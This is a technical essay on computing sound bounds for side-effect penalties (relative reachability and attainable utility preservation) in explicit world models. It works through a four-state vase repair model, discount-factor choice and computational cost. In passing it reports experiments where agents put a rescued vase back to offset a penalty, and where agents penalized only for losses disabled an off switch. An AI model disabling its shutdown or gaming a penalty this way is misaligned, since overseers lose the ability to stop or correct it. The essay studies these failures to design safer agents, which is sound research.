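# Computing sound bounds on relative reachability and attainable utility in explicit world models

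## What has to be computed and what makes a bound sound

Relative reachability and attainable utility preservation measure the side effects of an AI agent's actions. In this literature, a side effect is a disruption of the agent's surroundings that its task did not require. For example, a robot carrying a box across a room might break a vase that it could have walked around. Designers cannot list every disruption in advance, so both measures are based on what the agent could still do afterwards. Relative reachability averages how much harder it has become to reach each possible state of the world. Attainable utility preservation adds up how much the best achievable score has changed, in either direction, on each of a set of reward functions other than the task's own. Designers can add either measure to the agent's objective as a penalty or set a limit on it that no action may exceed.

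Researchers introduced both measures in 2018 and 2019 and tested them in small grid worlds, on agents that learned estimates of the relevant quantities by trial and error. Anyone who wants to permit an action because its penalty is low needs an upper limit on the true penalty, which an estimate does not provide. Algorithms can compute such limits from an explicit world model, which lists the states, the actions and the probabilities of moving between states.

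### Reachability and the repair model

The standard explicit world model is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions and, for each state x and action a, a fixed probability p(z|x,a) of moving to each next state z. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. One of the actions is the no-op, which *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) treats as equivalent to switching the agent off for one time step.

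They define the reachability of a state y from a state x as

R(x;y) = max over policies π of E[γ_r^N],

where N is the number of steps that π takes to get from x to y, and γ_r, the reachability discount factor, is a number above 0 and at most 1. If the best policy surely arrives in three steps, reachability is γ_r³. If no policy ever arrives, N is infinite and reachability is 0. At γ_r = 1 delay costs nothing, and only the probability of ever arriving matters. An algorithm does not have to search through policies, because reachability satisfies a recursion:

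R(y;y) = 1, and R(x;y) = γ_r · max over a of Σ_z p(z|x,a) R(z;y) for x ≠ y.

The maximum is taken over the agent's policies, so it measures the agent's options. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) raises this objection to attainable utility preservation and a related method based on future tasks, which it says protect "the agent's own options". The same objection applies to reachability. If only the robot can mend a vase, a broken vase still counts as partly recoverable, even if its owner could never get it mended.

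The repair model, which has four states, illustrates all of this. An agent is either at a shelf or away from it, and a vase on the shelf is either intact or broken. State A is "at the shelf, vase intact", B is "away, intact", C is "at the shelf, broken" and D is "away, broken". Moving takes the agent between A and B, or between C and D. Breaking the vase leads from A to C. Repairing it leads from C to A with probability p; otherwise the agent stays in C and may try again. A no-op is available in every state and leaves it unchanged.

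Only one of the sixteen reachabilities takes any work. From C, the sole way back to A is to repair, and waiting or walking off to D merely adds delay. Call R(C;A) ρ, and write γ for γ_r. One repair attempt costs a factor γ, succeeds with probability p, and otherwise leaves the agent where it was:

ρ = γ(p · 1 + (1−p) · ρ), and therefore ρ = γp / (1 − γ(1−p)).

We get the other entries by counting steps. From D the agent must first walk to the shelf, so R(D;A) = γρ. From A it can reach D by breaking the vase and walking away, so R(A;D) = γ².

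| From ↓ to → | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (at shelf, intact) | 1 | γ | γ | γ² |
| B (away, intact) | γ | 1 | γ² | γ³ |
| C (at shelf, broken) | ρ | γρ | 1 | γ |
| D (away, broken) | γρ | γ²ρ | γ | 1 |

With γ = 0.9 and p = 0.2, ρ is 0.18/0.28, or about 0.643. The numerical examples below use these values unless otherwise stated.

### The baseline state

A penalty compares the state the agent has brought about with a baseline state, and the choice of baseline matters. The obvious choice is the starting state, which works when the agent is the only source of change. Krakovna and colleagues show how it fails otherwise, using a conveyor-belt sushi environment in which a customer is about to eat a dish. Eating the dish is irreversible, so an agent under a relative reachability penalty with this baseline takes the dish off the belt.

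The inaction baseline avoids that. It is the state the world would be in had the agent done nothing since the start, so the customer's meal is part of the baseline and the agent incurs no penalty for it. But this baseline can give the agent an incentive to undo good work. Suppose a vase is about to fall off the belt and the agent earns a reward for rescuing it. The vase breaks in the inaction baseline, so the rescued vase counts as a deviation at every later step, and the agent may collect its reward and then put the vase back on the belt, which is called offsetting.

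Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, therefore introduced the stepwise inaction baseline: the state that would have followed had the agent done nothing instead of its last action only. Each action then incurs its penalty once. The price is blindness to delay. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it breaks, the breakage belongs to the baseline. The usual remedy is an inaction rollout, which follows the no-op forward from both the current and the baseline state and compares the two futures. Krakovna and colleagues replace each value V(s) by a discounted average along the rollout,

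RV(s) = (1−γ) Σ_k γ^k V(s_k),

where s_k is the state after k no-ops and γ is here the ordinary discount factor of the MDP. When no-ops have certain outcomes this satisfies RV(s) = (1−γ)V(s) + γ·RV(I(s)), with I(s) the state after one no-op. (The recursion printed in the paper also multiplies the last term by 1−γ, which does not follow from the sum. An implementer should use the sum.)

Even with rollouts, the stepwise baseline can leave the agent with no reason to prevent harm that its earlier action set in motion. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent that opens a door to go to the store, after which the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent shuts the door. The rollout penalises opening the door, but once the door is open, the broken vase is the default outcome, so the stepwise baseline gives the agent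 no reason to close it. The paper recommends running the no-op from the beginning of the episode instead, and relying on the task reward to discourage harmful offsetting.

The no-op itself can be a poor default. For a car on a winding road, doing nothing means a crash, and spilled coffee seems negligible compared with a crash. Krakovna (2018), in *AI Safety*, acknowledges that no-ops "are not always available or meaningful". Chance events add another difficulty because they make the baseline state random. If a visitor knocks over a vase one time in ten, the 2020 paper would compare the agent's effect with what this particular visitor was going to do, not with the average visitor. The paper says it is unclear how to implement this outside a simulator.

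The baseline determines which pairs of states enter the penalty, but the values needed at each state are the same for every baseline. In the repair model, the no-op changes nothing, so rollouts have no effect. After a single action from A, all of these baselines give A, so the choice between them does not matter in that case.

### The relative reachability penalty

The simplest deviation measure is unreachability, 1 − R(s;s′), where s is the current state and s′ the baseline. Without discounting, it reaches its maximum of 1 as soon as the agent does anything it can never reverse, so further damage doesn't increase it. Krakovna calls this a "what the hell effect". In one of the test environments, a box blocks the way to a goal, and the agent can push it into a corner, where it stays stuck, or aside, where it remains movable. Neither push allows an exact return to the start, so unreachability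 is 1 in both cases, and the agents took the shorter path, which required pushing the box into the corner.

Relative reachability looks at every state instead of the baseline state alone:

d_RR(s;s′) = (1/|S|) Σ_y max(R(s′;y) − R(s;y), 0).

For each target state y, relative reachability measures how much less reachable y is from the current state than from the baseline state, counting gains as zero. It then averages these losses over all |S| states, which gives a penalty between 0 and 1. Pushing a box into a corner puts more states out of reach than pushing it aside, so the penalty is higher.

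In the repair model, let the agent break the vase from A. The current state is C and the baseline is A. Reachability of A falls from 1 to ρ and that of B from γ to γρ, while C and D have become easier to reach and contribute nothing. The penalty is

(1+γ)(1−ρ)/4 ≈ 0.170.

If repair is impossible, ρ is 0 and the penalty rises to (1+γ)/4 = 0.475. Krakovna and colleagues get the same expression, (1+γ_r)/4, in a worked example with two vases that can't be repaired, where breaking one makes two of the four states unreachable. Walking from A to B also carries a penalty of (1−γ³)/4, or about 0.068, because discounting penalizes delay as well as lost reachability.

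### The attainable utility penalty

Reachability treats the ability to arrive at a state as the only thing worth keeping. Turner and colleagues replace the target states with auxiliary rewards, reward functions R_1, …, R_n that the agent is not asked to pursue. For each of them, the optimal Q-value Q_i(s,a) is the best expected discounted reward obtainable after taking action a in state s. The penalty is the total change relative to the no-op ∅:

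Penalty(s,a) = Σ_i |Q_i(s,a) − Q_i(s,∅)|.

Doubling a reward function doubles its Q-values, so Turner and colleagues divide the penalty by a scale term. This term is either the penalty of some mild action or, when all auxiliary rewards are positive, the sum Σ_i Q_i(s,∅). The agent then maximises R(s,a) − λ · Penalty(s,a)/Scale(s), where R is the task reward and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Their experiments used thirty random auxiliary rewards by default, and as few as five were enough to prevent side effects.

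One auxiliary reward in the repair model gives 1 for every step that begins with the vase intact, with a discount factor of 0.9. This reward is zero in C and D, but the scale term stays positive while p > 0. Doing nothing in A is worth 1/(1−0.9) = 10. The value of C is 10ρ, so breaking the vase is worth 1 + 0.9 × 10ρ ≈ 6.79. The penalty is therefore 3.21, or 0.321 after dividing by the scale of 10. Walking from A to B incurs no penalty under this reward, whereas relative reachability does penalize it.

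Because the penalty uses the absolute value, it applies to gains as well as losses. Attempting a repair in C raises the Q-value from 5.79 to 6.43, and the agent receives a scaled penalty of 0.11 for the increase. Turner and colleagues accept this because an agent that expects to be switched off if it does nothing can raise nearly all its attainable values by disabling the switch, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage that. Tests by Krakovna and colleagues partly support this reasoning. With the inaction baseline, agents penalized only for losses disabled an off switch, while agents penalized for all changes did not.

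Attainable utility reduces to relative reachability when there is one auxiliary reward per state, given only on first arrival, and only losses are counted. The two measures can therefore share most of their algorithms. Both are computed from optimal value functions, one for each target state in relative reachability and one for each auxiliary reward in attainable utility.

### The future-task reward

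The 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues derives a similar quantity from a different starting point. Side effects matter, on this account, because someone may want the agent to do something else later in the same environment. The agent therefore receives an additional reward for its ability to complete an unknown future task, which consists of reaching some goal state g:

r_aux(s) = β · D(s) · Σ_g F(g) · R(s;g).

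Here F is a probability distribution over goals (uniform in the paper), β is the weight of future tasks, and γ is the discount factor for the reachabilities. D(s) is 1 in a terminal state and 1−γ elsewhere.

In this form the reward brings back the sushi problem, because a dish left uneaten keeps more tasks possible. The agents in the experiments did take the dish. The remedy is to send an imaginary reference agent from the baseline state s′ towards the same goal, and to pay out only when both have arrived. If they need N and N′ steps, the value of the task becomes E[γ^max(N,N′)]. In a deterministic world this is simply the smaller of two discounted reachabilities:

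γ^max(N,N′) = min(γ^N, γ^N′) = min(R(s;g), R(s′;g)).

The link to relative reachability then follows from the identity max(R(s′;g) − R(s;g), 0) = R(s′;g) − min(R(s;g), R(s′;g)). The first term on the right depends only on the baseline. If the no-op runs from the start of the episode, the agent cannot influence the baseline, so minimising the loss is equivalent to maximising the smaller reachability.

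The equality fails when the model is stochastic. In the repair model, if the agent and the reference agent are both in C and the goal is A, each has reachability 0.643, so the smaller reachability is also 0.643. The expected future-task reward is only about 0.522, because the agents repair independently and the task gives its reward only when the slower one has finished. The smaller reachability is still an upper bound, because γ^max(N,N′) never exceeds γ^N or γ^N′. The product of the two reachabilities, here 0.413, is a lower bound, because the slower agent needs at most N + N′ steps. An algorithm that has bounded the reachabilities can therefore bound the future-task reward, though not tightly.

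### Estimates, bounds and the world model

A sound bound on a value V in a given model is a number L with a proof that L ≤ V, or a number U with a proof that V ≤ U. A sound bound need not be close to V. For example, 0 and 1 are sound bounds on every reachability, but they are useless. An estimate that is usually within one per cent of V is not a bound if nobody can tell when its error is larger.

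The published implementations produce estimates. Krakovna and colleagues (2018) initially treat every state as unreachable from every other, then shorten the recorded paths as the agent sees transitions, assuming that the environment is deterministic. If the first repair succeeds in the repair model, the agent sees a one-step path from C to A and records R(C;A) = γ = 0.9, although the true value is 0.643. Once it has recorded the other transitions, it computes a penalty of 0.0475 for breaking the vase, instead of 0.170. Before it has seen any repair, it overestimates the penalty as 0.475. Turner and colleagues prove that their learned penalty converges with probability 1, but this result does not bound the error after 6,000 episodes. Function approximation adds further error. In the 2020 experiments, agents with exactly computed future-task rewards never broke the vase, while agents that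 approximated those rewards with a neural network averaged 0.12 side effects per episode.

Even when the model is known, computed values can be far from the true ones. Value iteration, the textbook method, starts from a guess and repeatedly updates every state's value from the values of its successors. Starting from zero, it approaches reachability from below, and programs commonly stop when the values hardly change any more. If repair succeeds once in a million attempts and γ_r = 1, the true R(C;A) is 1, since the agent can keep trying for ever. The first update yields 0.000001, the next adds slightly less than that, and a program that stops when changes drop below a millionth returns about 0.000002. *Correct Approximation of Stationary Distributions* (2023) reports that, until a few years before it appeared, all model checkers (programs that verify properties of such models) used stopping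 rules "without any actual guarantees", even for plain reachability.

The iterates in that example are valid lower bounds, but bounding a penalty also requires upper bounds, because a penalty subtracts one value from another. Showing that a loss is small requires an upper bound on the baseline's reachability and a lower bound on the current state's. Methods that maintain a sequence of lower bounds and a sequence of upper bounds can stop at any time and still enclose the true value. *Monte Carlo Tree Search for Verifying Reachability in Markov Decision Processes* (2018) states this property as V ∈ [L^n, U^n] after n updates.

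These bounds hold for the model, and the world may differ from it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) builds a general framework around that distinction. In this framework, a guaranteed-safe system has a world model that describes how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings, a safety specification that states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The paper ranks verifiers from 0 (no quantitative guarantee) to 10 (a proof short enough for people to check), with a sound bound on the probability of failure at level 9. A ceiling on a side-effect penalty could serve as a safety specification. *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, May 2026), the thesis of a British research programme in this field, mentions a similar idea, upper bounds on the probability of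 harm "relative to a do-nothing counterfactual". Because the model may be wrong, Dalrymple and colleagues discount confidence in the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, confidence in a property proved over n steps should be at least (1−ε)^n, which is only 37 per cent for ε = 0.001 and a thousand steps. They also allow models that return a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, so that a guarantee can cover what the modeller does not know. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists verifiable world models among its research goals and calls them challenging to construct. In the repair model, an upper bound of 0.18 on the penalty for breaking the vase is sound when p = 0.2, but if the real chance of a successful repair is 0.1, the penalty is 0.25, and further computation on the original model will not reveal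 the error.

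## Choosing the reachability discount factor

The reachability discount factor γ_r is part of the definition of the penalty, so a designer has to choose it before running any algorithm. A bound computed with an unsuitable γ_r may be sound, but it bounds the wrong quantity. At γ_r = 1, an action causes a loss only if it lowers the probability of ever reaching some state. At any smaller value, reaching a state later also counts as a loss. Suppose a robot has broken a vase that it can mend, but only after about a thousand attempts. The penalty is zero without discounting, but with discounting it may be nearly as high as for a vase beyond repair.

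### The limit and the repair model

Krakovna and colleagues prove in an appendix that, for every pair of states, discounted reachability tends to undiscounted reachability as γ_r tends to 1. For a single policy this is easy to see. On runs that arrive, γ_r^N tends to 1, and on runs that never arrive it is 0 throughout, so its expected value tends to the probability of arriving. The maximum over policies needs more care because the best policy may change with γ_r, and the published proof assumes at this point that the limit exists. A finite model doesn't need the assumption. Write P(x;y) for undiscounted reachability, and let π* be a policy that attains it. Then

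E[γ_r^N under π*] ≤ R(x;y) ≤ P(x;y).

The left inequality holds because π* is one of the policies in the maximum. The right one holds because γ_r^N is at most 1 on runs that arrive and 0 on the others. The left-hand side tends to P(x;y), so R(x;y) does too. The right inequality also implies that a sound lower bound on discounted reachability is a sound lower bound on the probability of ever arriving.

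The result says nothing about how close to 1 the factor has to be. In the repair model (writing γ for γ_r again), breaking the vase lowers the reachability of A by

1 − ρ = (1−γ) / (1−γ+γp).

For a fixed p above 0 this goes to 0 as γ goes to 1. For a fixed γ below 1, however, a small enough p brings it as close to 1 as one likes. The penalty for breaking the vase is this loss times (1+γ)/4, and the penalty for walking away from A is (1−γ³)/4:

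| Action from A | γ_r = 0.9 | γ_r = 0.99 | γ_r = 0.999 | γ_r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break the vase, p = 0.1 | 0.250 | 0.046 | 0.005 | 0 |
| Break the vase, p = 0.001 | 0.471 | 0.453 | 0.250 | 0 |
| Break the vase, p = 0 | 0.475 | 0.4975 | 0.49975 | 0.5 |
| Walk to B | 0.068 | 0.0074 | 0.0007 | 0 |

With a discount factor of 0.99, the penalty for breaking a vase that takes ten attempts on average to mend is about a tenth of the penalty for breaking one that can't be mended. If mending takes a thousand attempts on average, the penalty is almost the same as for a vase that can't be mended. The undiscounted penalty is zero for both mendable vases. No factor below 1 gives the undiscounted answer in every model. *On Minimizing Total Discounted Cost in MDPs Subject to Reachability Constraints* (2021) notes more generally that, without restrictive assumptions on the model, discounted totals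 cannot express reachability probabilities.

The discount factor matters much less in some parts of control theory. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) computes a value function whose sign alone indicates whether a system can reach its target. Discounting changes the values but not their signs, so the reachable set stays the same. Similarly, in relative reachability, R(x;y) is positive exactly when some sequence of actions leads from x to y with positive probability, whatever the discount factor. But the penalty depends on the sizes of the values, so γ_r generally affects it.

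### A random deadline

A factor below 1 can be read as a constant risk of shutdown. Suppose that at each step, whatever the agent does, the system shuts down permanently with probability 1−γ_r. The probability of getting through N steps is γ_r^N, so R(x;y) is the highest achievable probability of reaching y before the shutdown. The shutdown comes after 1/(1−γ_r) steps on average, which is 100 steps at 0.99. *Maximizing the Probability of Attaining a Target Prior to Extinction* (Chatterjee, Cinquemani and Lygeros, 2009) derives this reading for an agent that must also avoid a forbidden region, but numbers the steps from 0, which makes the mean 99. *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (2017) builds the same idea into a specification language, where "eventually" means within k steps and k is a geometrically distributed random number.

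The formula gives exactly one quarter when p = 1−γ_r, that is, when the average number of repair attempts equals the average deadline, which explains the 0.250 entries in the table. Repairs much faster than the deadline incur little penalty, and much slower ones are penalized nearly as much as a permanent loss.

A random deadline is different from a fixed one. Discounted reachability under a given policy is a weighted average of the probabilities of arriving within n steps, over all n:

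E[γ_r^N] = Σ_n (1−γ_r) γ_r^n · P(N ≤ n), with n running from 0.

*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses an average of this form to replace infinitely many survival requirements, one for each time, with a single discounted requirement. Meeting all the separate requirements guarantees the averaged one, but the reverse does not hold. In *Reachability and safety objectives in Markov decision processes on long but finite horizons*, Ashkenazi-Golan, Flesch and colleagues (2019) give an example where the discounted average favours one action and long deadlines favour another. The first action has an 11 per cent chance of reaching the target at every step. The second has a 50 per cent chance at the first step and 10 per cent at each later one. Both eventually reach the target with probability 1. The second has the shorter expected time (6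 steps against about 9.1) and the higher discounted value (0.945 against 0.916 at a factor of 0.99). Yet for any deadline of 53 steps or more, the first is more likely to have reached the target. The difference is small here, since both probabilities are above 99.7 per cent by then, but a designer with a fixed deadline should compute the probability of meeting it directly.

A discounted value still implies something about fixed deadlines. A run that arrives after more than T steps contributes at most γ_r^(T+1), so the policy that attains R arrives within T steps with probability at least

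(R − γ_r^(T+1)) / (1 − γ_r^(T+1)).

For the broken vase with p = 0.1 and γ_r = 0.99, R(C;A) is 0.908, which implies that the probability of a repair within 100 steps is at least 0.856. This bound is sound but loose, since the true probability is 0.99997.

The random deadline also assumes a constant risk of shutdown. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) analyses the case where the risk per unit of time is constant but unknown and follows a gamma distribution. The chance of surviving to time t is then (1 + t/β)^(−α), which falls much more slowly than an exponential. If the risk averages 0.01 with α = 1 and β = 100, the chance of surviving 1,000 steps is about 9 per cent, whereas a known risk of 0.01 gives less than 0.005 per cent. No single γ_r can reproduce this curve. A designer who is this unsure of the time scale would do better to compute the penalty at several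 factors, which requires a separate set of reachability values for each.

### Discounting in systems theory

Computer scientists who verify hardware and software had this debate earlier. De Alfaro, Henzinger and Majumdar (2003) argue in *Discounting the future in systems theory* that discounting belongs in engineering as well as in economics, since "a potential bug in the far-away future is less troubling than a potential ...". In a companion paper, *Quantitative Verification and Control via the Mu-Calculus*, de Alfaro (2003) objects that a system satisfies an ordinary, undiscounted reachability property even if it reaches the target long after its own reasonable life expectancy. De Alfaro instead proposes giving the value α^k to a run that reaches the target after k steps, which is Krakovna and colleagues' definition with α in place of γ_r.

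Discounting a future bug makes the verdict more lenient, whereas discounting reachability makes a side-effect penalty stricter on slow recoveries, because states that take longer to reach count for less. But the baseline is discounted too. At γ_r = 0.99, a state 500 steps away has a baseline reachability of only 0.0066, so destroying all access to it adds at most 0.0066/|S| to the penalty, compared with 1/|S| without discounting. A lower γ_r therefore makes the penalty more sensitive to nearby delays and less sensitive to the permanent loss of remote states. The discounted penalty is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the undiscounted one, even though each discounted reachability is a lower bound on its undiscounted counterpart.

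### What the choice changes

The most awkward property of the undiscounted penalty is its jump at p = 0. Suppose a thousand attempts to mend vases like this one have all failed. That is what one would expect if p = 0, but it would also happen 37 per cent of the time if p = 0.001. The undiscounted penalty is 0.5 if p = 0 and 0 if p = 0.001, and no finite number of failures can rule out a small positive p. At γ_r = 0.99 the two penalties are 0.4975 and 0.453, so it hardly matters which value of p is right. Discounting generally has this effect. De Alfaro and colleagues list among the mathematical benefits of their theory that a small perturbation of the system can cause only a small change in its discounted properties. *Model Checking Discounted Temporal Properties* (2003) calls ordinary true-or-false temporal logic "fragile" because it lacks this robustness, and Alur, Bastani and colleagues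 (2023), in *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL*, note that the sensitivity to small changes rules out the usual learning guarantees unless one makes further assumptions.

The protection weakens as γ_r approaches 1. In the repair model, the penalty is most sensitive to p near zero, where its slope is about 49 at γ_r = 0.99 and about 499 at γ_r = 0.999. An error of 0.001 in p can move the penalty by at most 0.05 at γ_r = 0.99, but by about half its range at γ_r = 0.999. This matters in practice when p is known only to lie in an interval that includes or comes close to 0.

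Discounting also determines how much delay is equivalent to a given risk. At 0.99, a 50 per cent chance of arriving immediately, with permanent failure otherwise, has the same value as certain arrival after 69 steps, because 0.99^69 ≈ 0.5. A one per cent risk of permanent loss is equivalent to a delay of one step. In work on robot control, *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026) treats combining the two as an advantage, because one number then reflects both how likely a future constraint violation is and how soon it would come. For side effects, it is more of a problem. A loss of 0.5 may mean a 50 per cent chance that the vase is gone for good, or that it will certainly be back in an hour, and most owners would not regard these as equally bad.

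The choice of γ_r also affects which policy determines R. Suppose the agent can restore a state by a safe route that takes 70 steps or by a risky one that takes one step and fails permanently half the time. The safe route gives the higher reachability only if γ_r^69 > 0.5, that is, if γ_r is above about 0.99. Below that, R is the value of the risky route. Every finite model has such a threshold, above which any policy that is optimal under discounting also maximises the probability of ever reaching the state. Grand-Clément and Petrik named it the Blackwell discount factor, and *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies it to goal-reaching tasks. The threshold depends on the model and can be arbitrarily close to 1, so a designer can't look it up in advance.

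Planners that measure progress by the estimated time to a goal can make a related mistake. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (2026) proves that if the estimate is the same in both directions, an irreversible outcome adds at most three times the planning horizon to the score of a possible future, however long the episode is. The planner may then prefer a route that risks the irreversible outcome to a longer, safe one. Relative reachability doesn't assume this symmetry, since R(A;C) and R(C;A) are separate quantities. However, it still assigns a finite penalty to irreversibility, and γ_r determines how much delay receives the same penalty.

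Averaging over states extends the trade-off between delay and permanent loss from one state to many. If 100 states all have baseline reachability r, delaying each by one step at γ_r = 0.99 adds 100 × 0.01r = r to the summed penalty, the same as losing one of them permanently. In the repair model, under the stepwise inaction baseline, walking from A to B adds a penalty of 0.0074, and walking back adds 0.0025 because B is then one step further away. About fifty round trips add up to the penalty for breaking a vase that nobody can mend, whereas without discounting the penalty for any number of walks is zero. I see no reason to think that fifty walks across a room are as bad as a broken vase, and a designer who adds up discounted penalties over a long episode, or caps their total, should expect trouble here.

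### What the experiments showed

Krakovna and colleagues compared γ_r = 0.99 with γ_r = 1 in their grid worlds. The results differed most clearly in the vase environment, the conveyor-belt test for offsetting, where rescuing the vase gives the agent 50 points. Episodes lasted 20 steps, and moving did not reduce the reward. The agents learned by tabular Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that stores one value for each state and action. They explored gradually less over 9,000 episodes and then not at all for another 1,000. For each penalty, the researchers tried eight weights between 0.1 and 300, kept the best, and averaged the results over 20 random seeds. On their scale, 1 means the agent rescued the vase and left it alone, and 0 means it put the vase back on the belt.

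With the inaction baseline, discounted relative reachability scored 0, while an agent with no penalty scored 0.98, so the discounted penalty made performance worse in this environment. The agent did not offset under the undiscounted version that counts only losses of reachability.

The repair model shows why. In state A, the agent stands at the shelf with the rescued vase, while in the baseline state C the vase has broken. The states with a broken vase are one step further from A than from C, since the agent would first have to break the vase. At γ_r = 0.99, the resulting penalty is (1−γ_r²)/4, or about 0.005, at every step until the agent breaks it. The agent already has its reward, so even this small penalty is a reason to break the vase. Without discounting, no reachability is lost, because the agent can still reach the broken states with certainty. If gains in reachability count as well,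 and the vase is beyond repair in the baseline, the undiscounted penalty for the rescue is 0.5. In the experiments, the undiscounted penalty on absolute changes did produce offsetting.

So the failure follows from the definition, and better learning would not fix it. Turner and colleagues tested their version of relative reachability with a factor of 0.996 and the inaction baseline. Their agent also put the vase back, even though it planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model instead of learning by trial and error. With the stepwise inaction baseline, every penalty that Krakovna and colleagues tried performed well in the vase environment, discounted or not. They concluded that a penalty that also applies to reversible changes needs the stepwise baseline. This is in tension with later advice from some of the same researchers to run the no-op from the start of the episode. With γ_r below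 1, following that advice means the agent has no incentive except the task reward to keep the vase off the belt.

For attainable utility, Turner and colleagues varied the discount factor in their Options environment, a version of the box-pushing task in which an agent scored 1 for reaching the goal and lost 2 for wedging the crate in a corner. Performance was best at a factor of about 0.996 and fell on either side. At low factors, the optimal values depend mostly on the agent's immediate surroundings, so every movement carries a substantial penalty. This follows from the definition of attainable utility, so exact computation would have the same problem. Near 1, performance fell because the agents needed more experience to learn the auxiliary values than their 6,000 episodes provided. Exact computation with an explicit model avoids this second problem, although it may take longer when the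 factor is near 1. Because the best value of 0.996 depends partly on the amount of training, I would not carry it over to exact computation.

Unlike relative reachability, attainable utility can diverge at a discount factor of 1. The auxiliary reward of 1 per step for an intact vase sums to 10 at a factor of 0.9 and 100 at 0.99, and diverges at 1. Krakovna and colleagues left out the undiscounted version because of convergence problems. For factors below 1, dividing by the scale term keeps the penalty bounded. The scaled penalty for breaking the vase is γ(1−ρ), which tends to 0 as the factor approaches 1 if repair is possible and to 1 if it isn't, so the limit has the same jump at p = 0.

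### A procedure based on recovery time

Most people would struggle to name a discount factor, but they can often say how long they are willing to wait for something to be fixed. That waiting time and a ceiling on the penalty are enough to choose γ_r.

Let s be the current state and s′ the baseline. One way of reaching any target y from s is to return to s′ first and continue from there, so R(s;y) ≥ R(s;s′) · R(s′;y). The loss for each target is then at most 1 − R(s;s′), and so is the average. If some policy returns to s′ in m steps on average, R(s;s′) is at least γ_r^m, because γ_r^N is a convex function of N. Together these give

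d_RR(s;s′) ≤ 1 − γ_r^m.

This applies to a direct comparison of two states, without inaction rollouts. The choice of γ_r then goes as follows.

1. Decide what one step of the model means in real time, and express the longest acceptable average recovery time as a number of steps T.
2. Choose a ceiling κ for the penalty, low enough that the smallest permanent loss worth preventing exceeds it. The permanent loss of a fraction φ of all states, with average baseline reachability r, costs φr.
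3. Set γ_r = (1−κ)^(1/T). Every action whose effects the agent can reverse in T steps on average now has a penalty of at most κ.
4. Check the remote states. A state d steps from the baseline has weight γ_r^d, so if important states are much further away than T/κ steps, their loss will barely register. Raising γ_r corrects this and keeps the guarantee in step 3, but it also lets slower recoveries through.
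5. Compute the undiscounted penalty as well, and list the states whose reachability falls from a positive value to exactly 0. The list is the same for every γ_r.

Suppose that a step in the repair model takes a minute, the longest acceptable recovery time is an hour, and the ceiling is 0.05. Then γ_r = 0.95^(1/60) ≈ 0.99915. The penalty for breaking the vase is 0.004 when p = 0.1, which is allowed. It is 0.230 when p = 0.001 and 0.4998 when p = 0, both of which exceed the ceiling. If the designer had chosen γ_r = 0.99 with the same ceiling, the guarantee would have covered only recoveries of up to about five minutes.

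The guarantee ensures that acceptable recoveries pass, but some slower ones pass too. In this example, the penalty stays below 0.05 until p drops to about 0.0077, when a repair takes 130 minutes on average. The penalty stays this low because it averages the loss over all states, and breaking the vase affects only half of them. A designer who needs a strict limit on recovery time should constrain R(s;s′) itself or the probability of returning by the deadline.

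Keeping the two penalties of step 5 separate, each with its own upper limit, is safer than merging them into one rule. The merged rule would first maximise the probability of ever returning, then use a discounted cost to choose among the policies that achieve that maximum. *On Minimizing Total Discounted Cost in MDPs Subject to Reachability Constraints* shows that such a rule can fail to have an optimal policy.

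## Estimating the cost and sharing work between targets and rewards

Relative reachability requires a separate set of values for every target state, so a model with 10,000 states requires 10,000 sets. Attainable utility requires only one set per auxiliary reward, which takes far less computation in most models. Targets and rewards share transition probabilities, so an algorithm can reuse some work between them, though most ways of doing so give only an upper bound or only a lower bound.

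The operation counts below are for textbook algorithms, which are not necessarily the fastest known. A faster algorithm would lower the counts without changing which bounds are sound.

### Deterministic models

If actions are deterministic, the best policy follows a shortest path, so R(x;y) = γ_r^d(x,y), where d(x,y) is the number of steps on the shortest path from x to y. A breadth-first search backwards from y visits states in order of their distance to y, so a single search gives d(x,y) for every x.

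A model with 10,000 states and four actions has 40,000 transitions, and one search examines each transition at most once. Searching for all 10,000 targets takes at most 4 × 10^8 examinations, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds. The distances are exact, so the lower and upper bounds are equal, apart from rounding in the powers of γ_r.

Checking a single action takes even less computation. A forward search from the current state finds its distance to every target, and a second search does the same for the baseline. Together, the two searches examine 80,000 transitions, which is enough to compute the whole penalty.

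The forward search does not work for stochastic models, where the best action in a state can depend on the target and on how earlier chance events turned out. Each target therefore needs its own maximisation over policies.

### Stochastic models

Suppose each action now has three possible successors. One sweep of value iteration updates every state by trying each action and weighting the successors' values by their probabilities, which takes 10,000 × 4 × 3 = 120,000 multiplications. Each sweep multiplies the largest remaining error by at most γ. Reachabilities lie between 0 and 1, so the initial error is at most 1. With γ = 0.99, an accuracy of 10^-6 therefore takes 1,375 sweeps, the smallest n for which 0.99^n ≤ 10^-6. This comes to 1.65 × 10^8 multiplications per target and 1.65 × 10^12 for all targets.

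Auxiliary rewards between 0 and 1 have values of up to 1/(1−γ) = 100, so the initial error can be a hundred times larger than for reachability, and the same accuracy takes 1,833 sweeps. Computing the values for thirty such rewards takes about 6.6 × 10^9 multiplications, 250 times fewer than relative reachability. At a billion multiplications a second, the thirty rewards take seven seconds and relative reachability takes 27 minutes.

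Several choices change these totals:

- Keeping both a lower and an upper bound roughly doubles them.
- Relaxing the accuracy to 10^-3 halves the work for reachability, to 688 sweeps per target. This is often enough, since the error in the penalty is then at most 0.002.
- Raising γ is expensive. The factor of 0.99915 that corresponds to an hour's recovery time and a ceiling of 0.05 takes 16,161 sweeps per target, nearly twelve times as many as 0.99.

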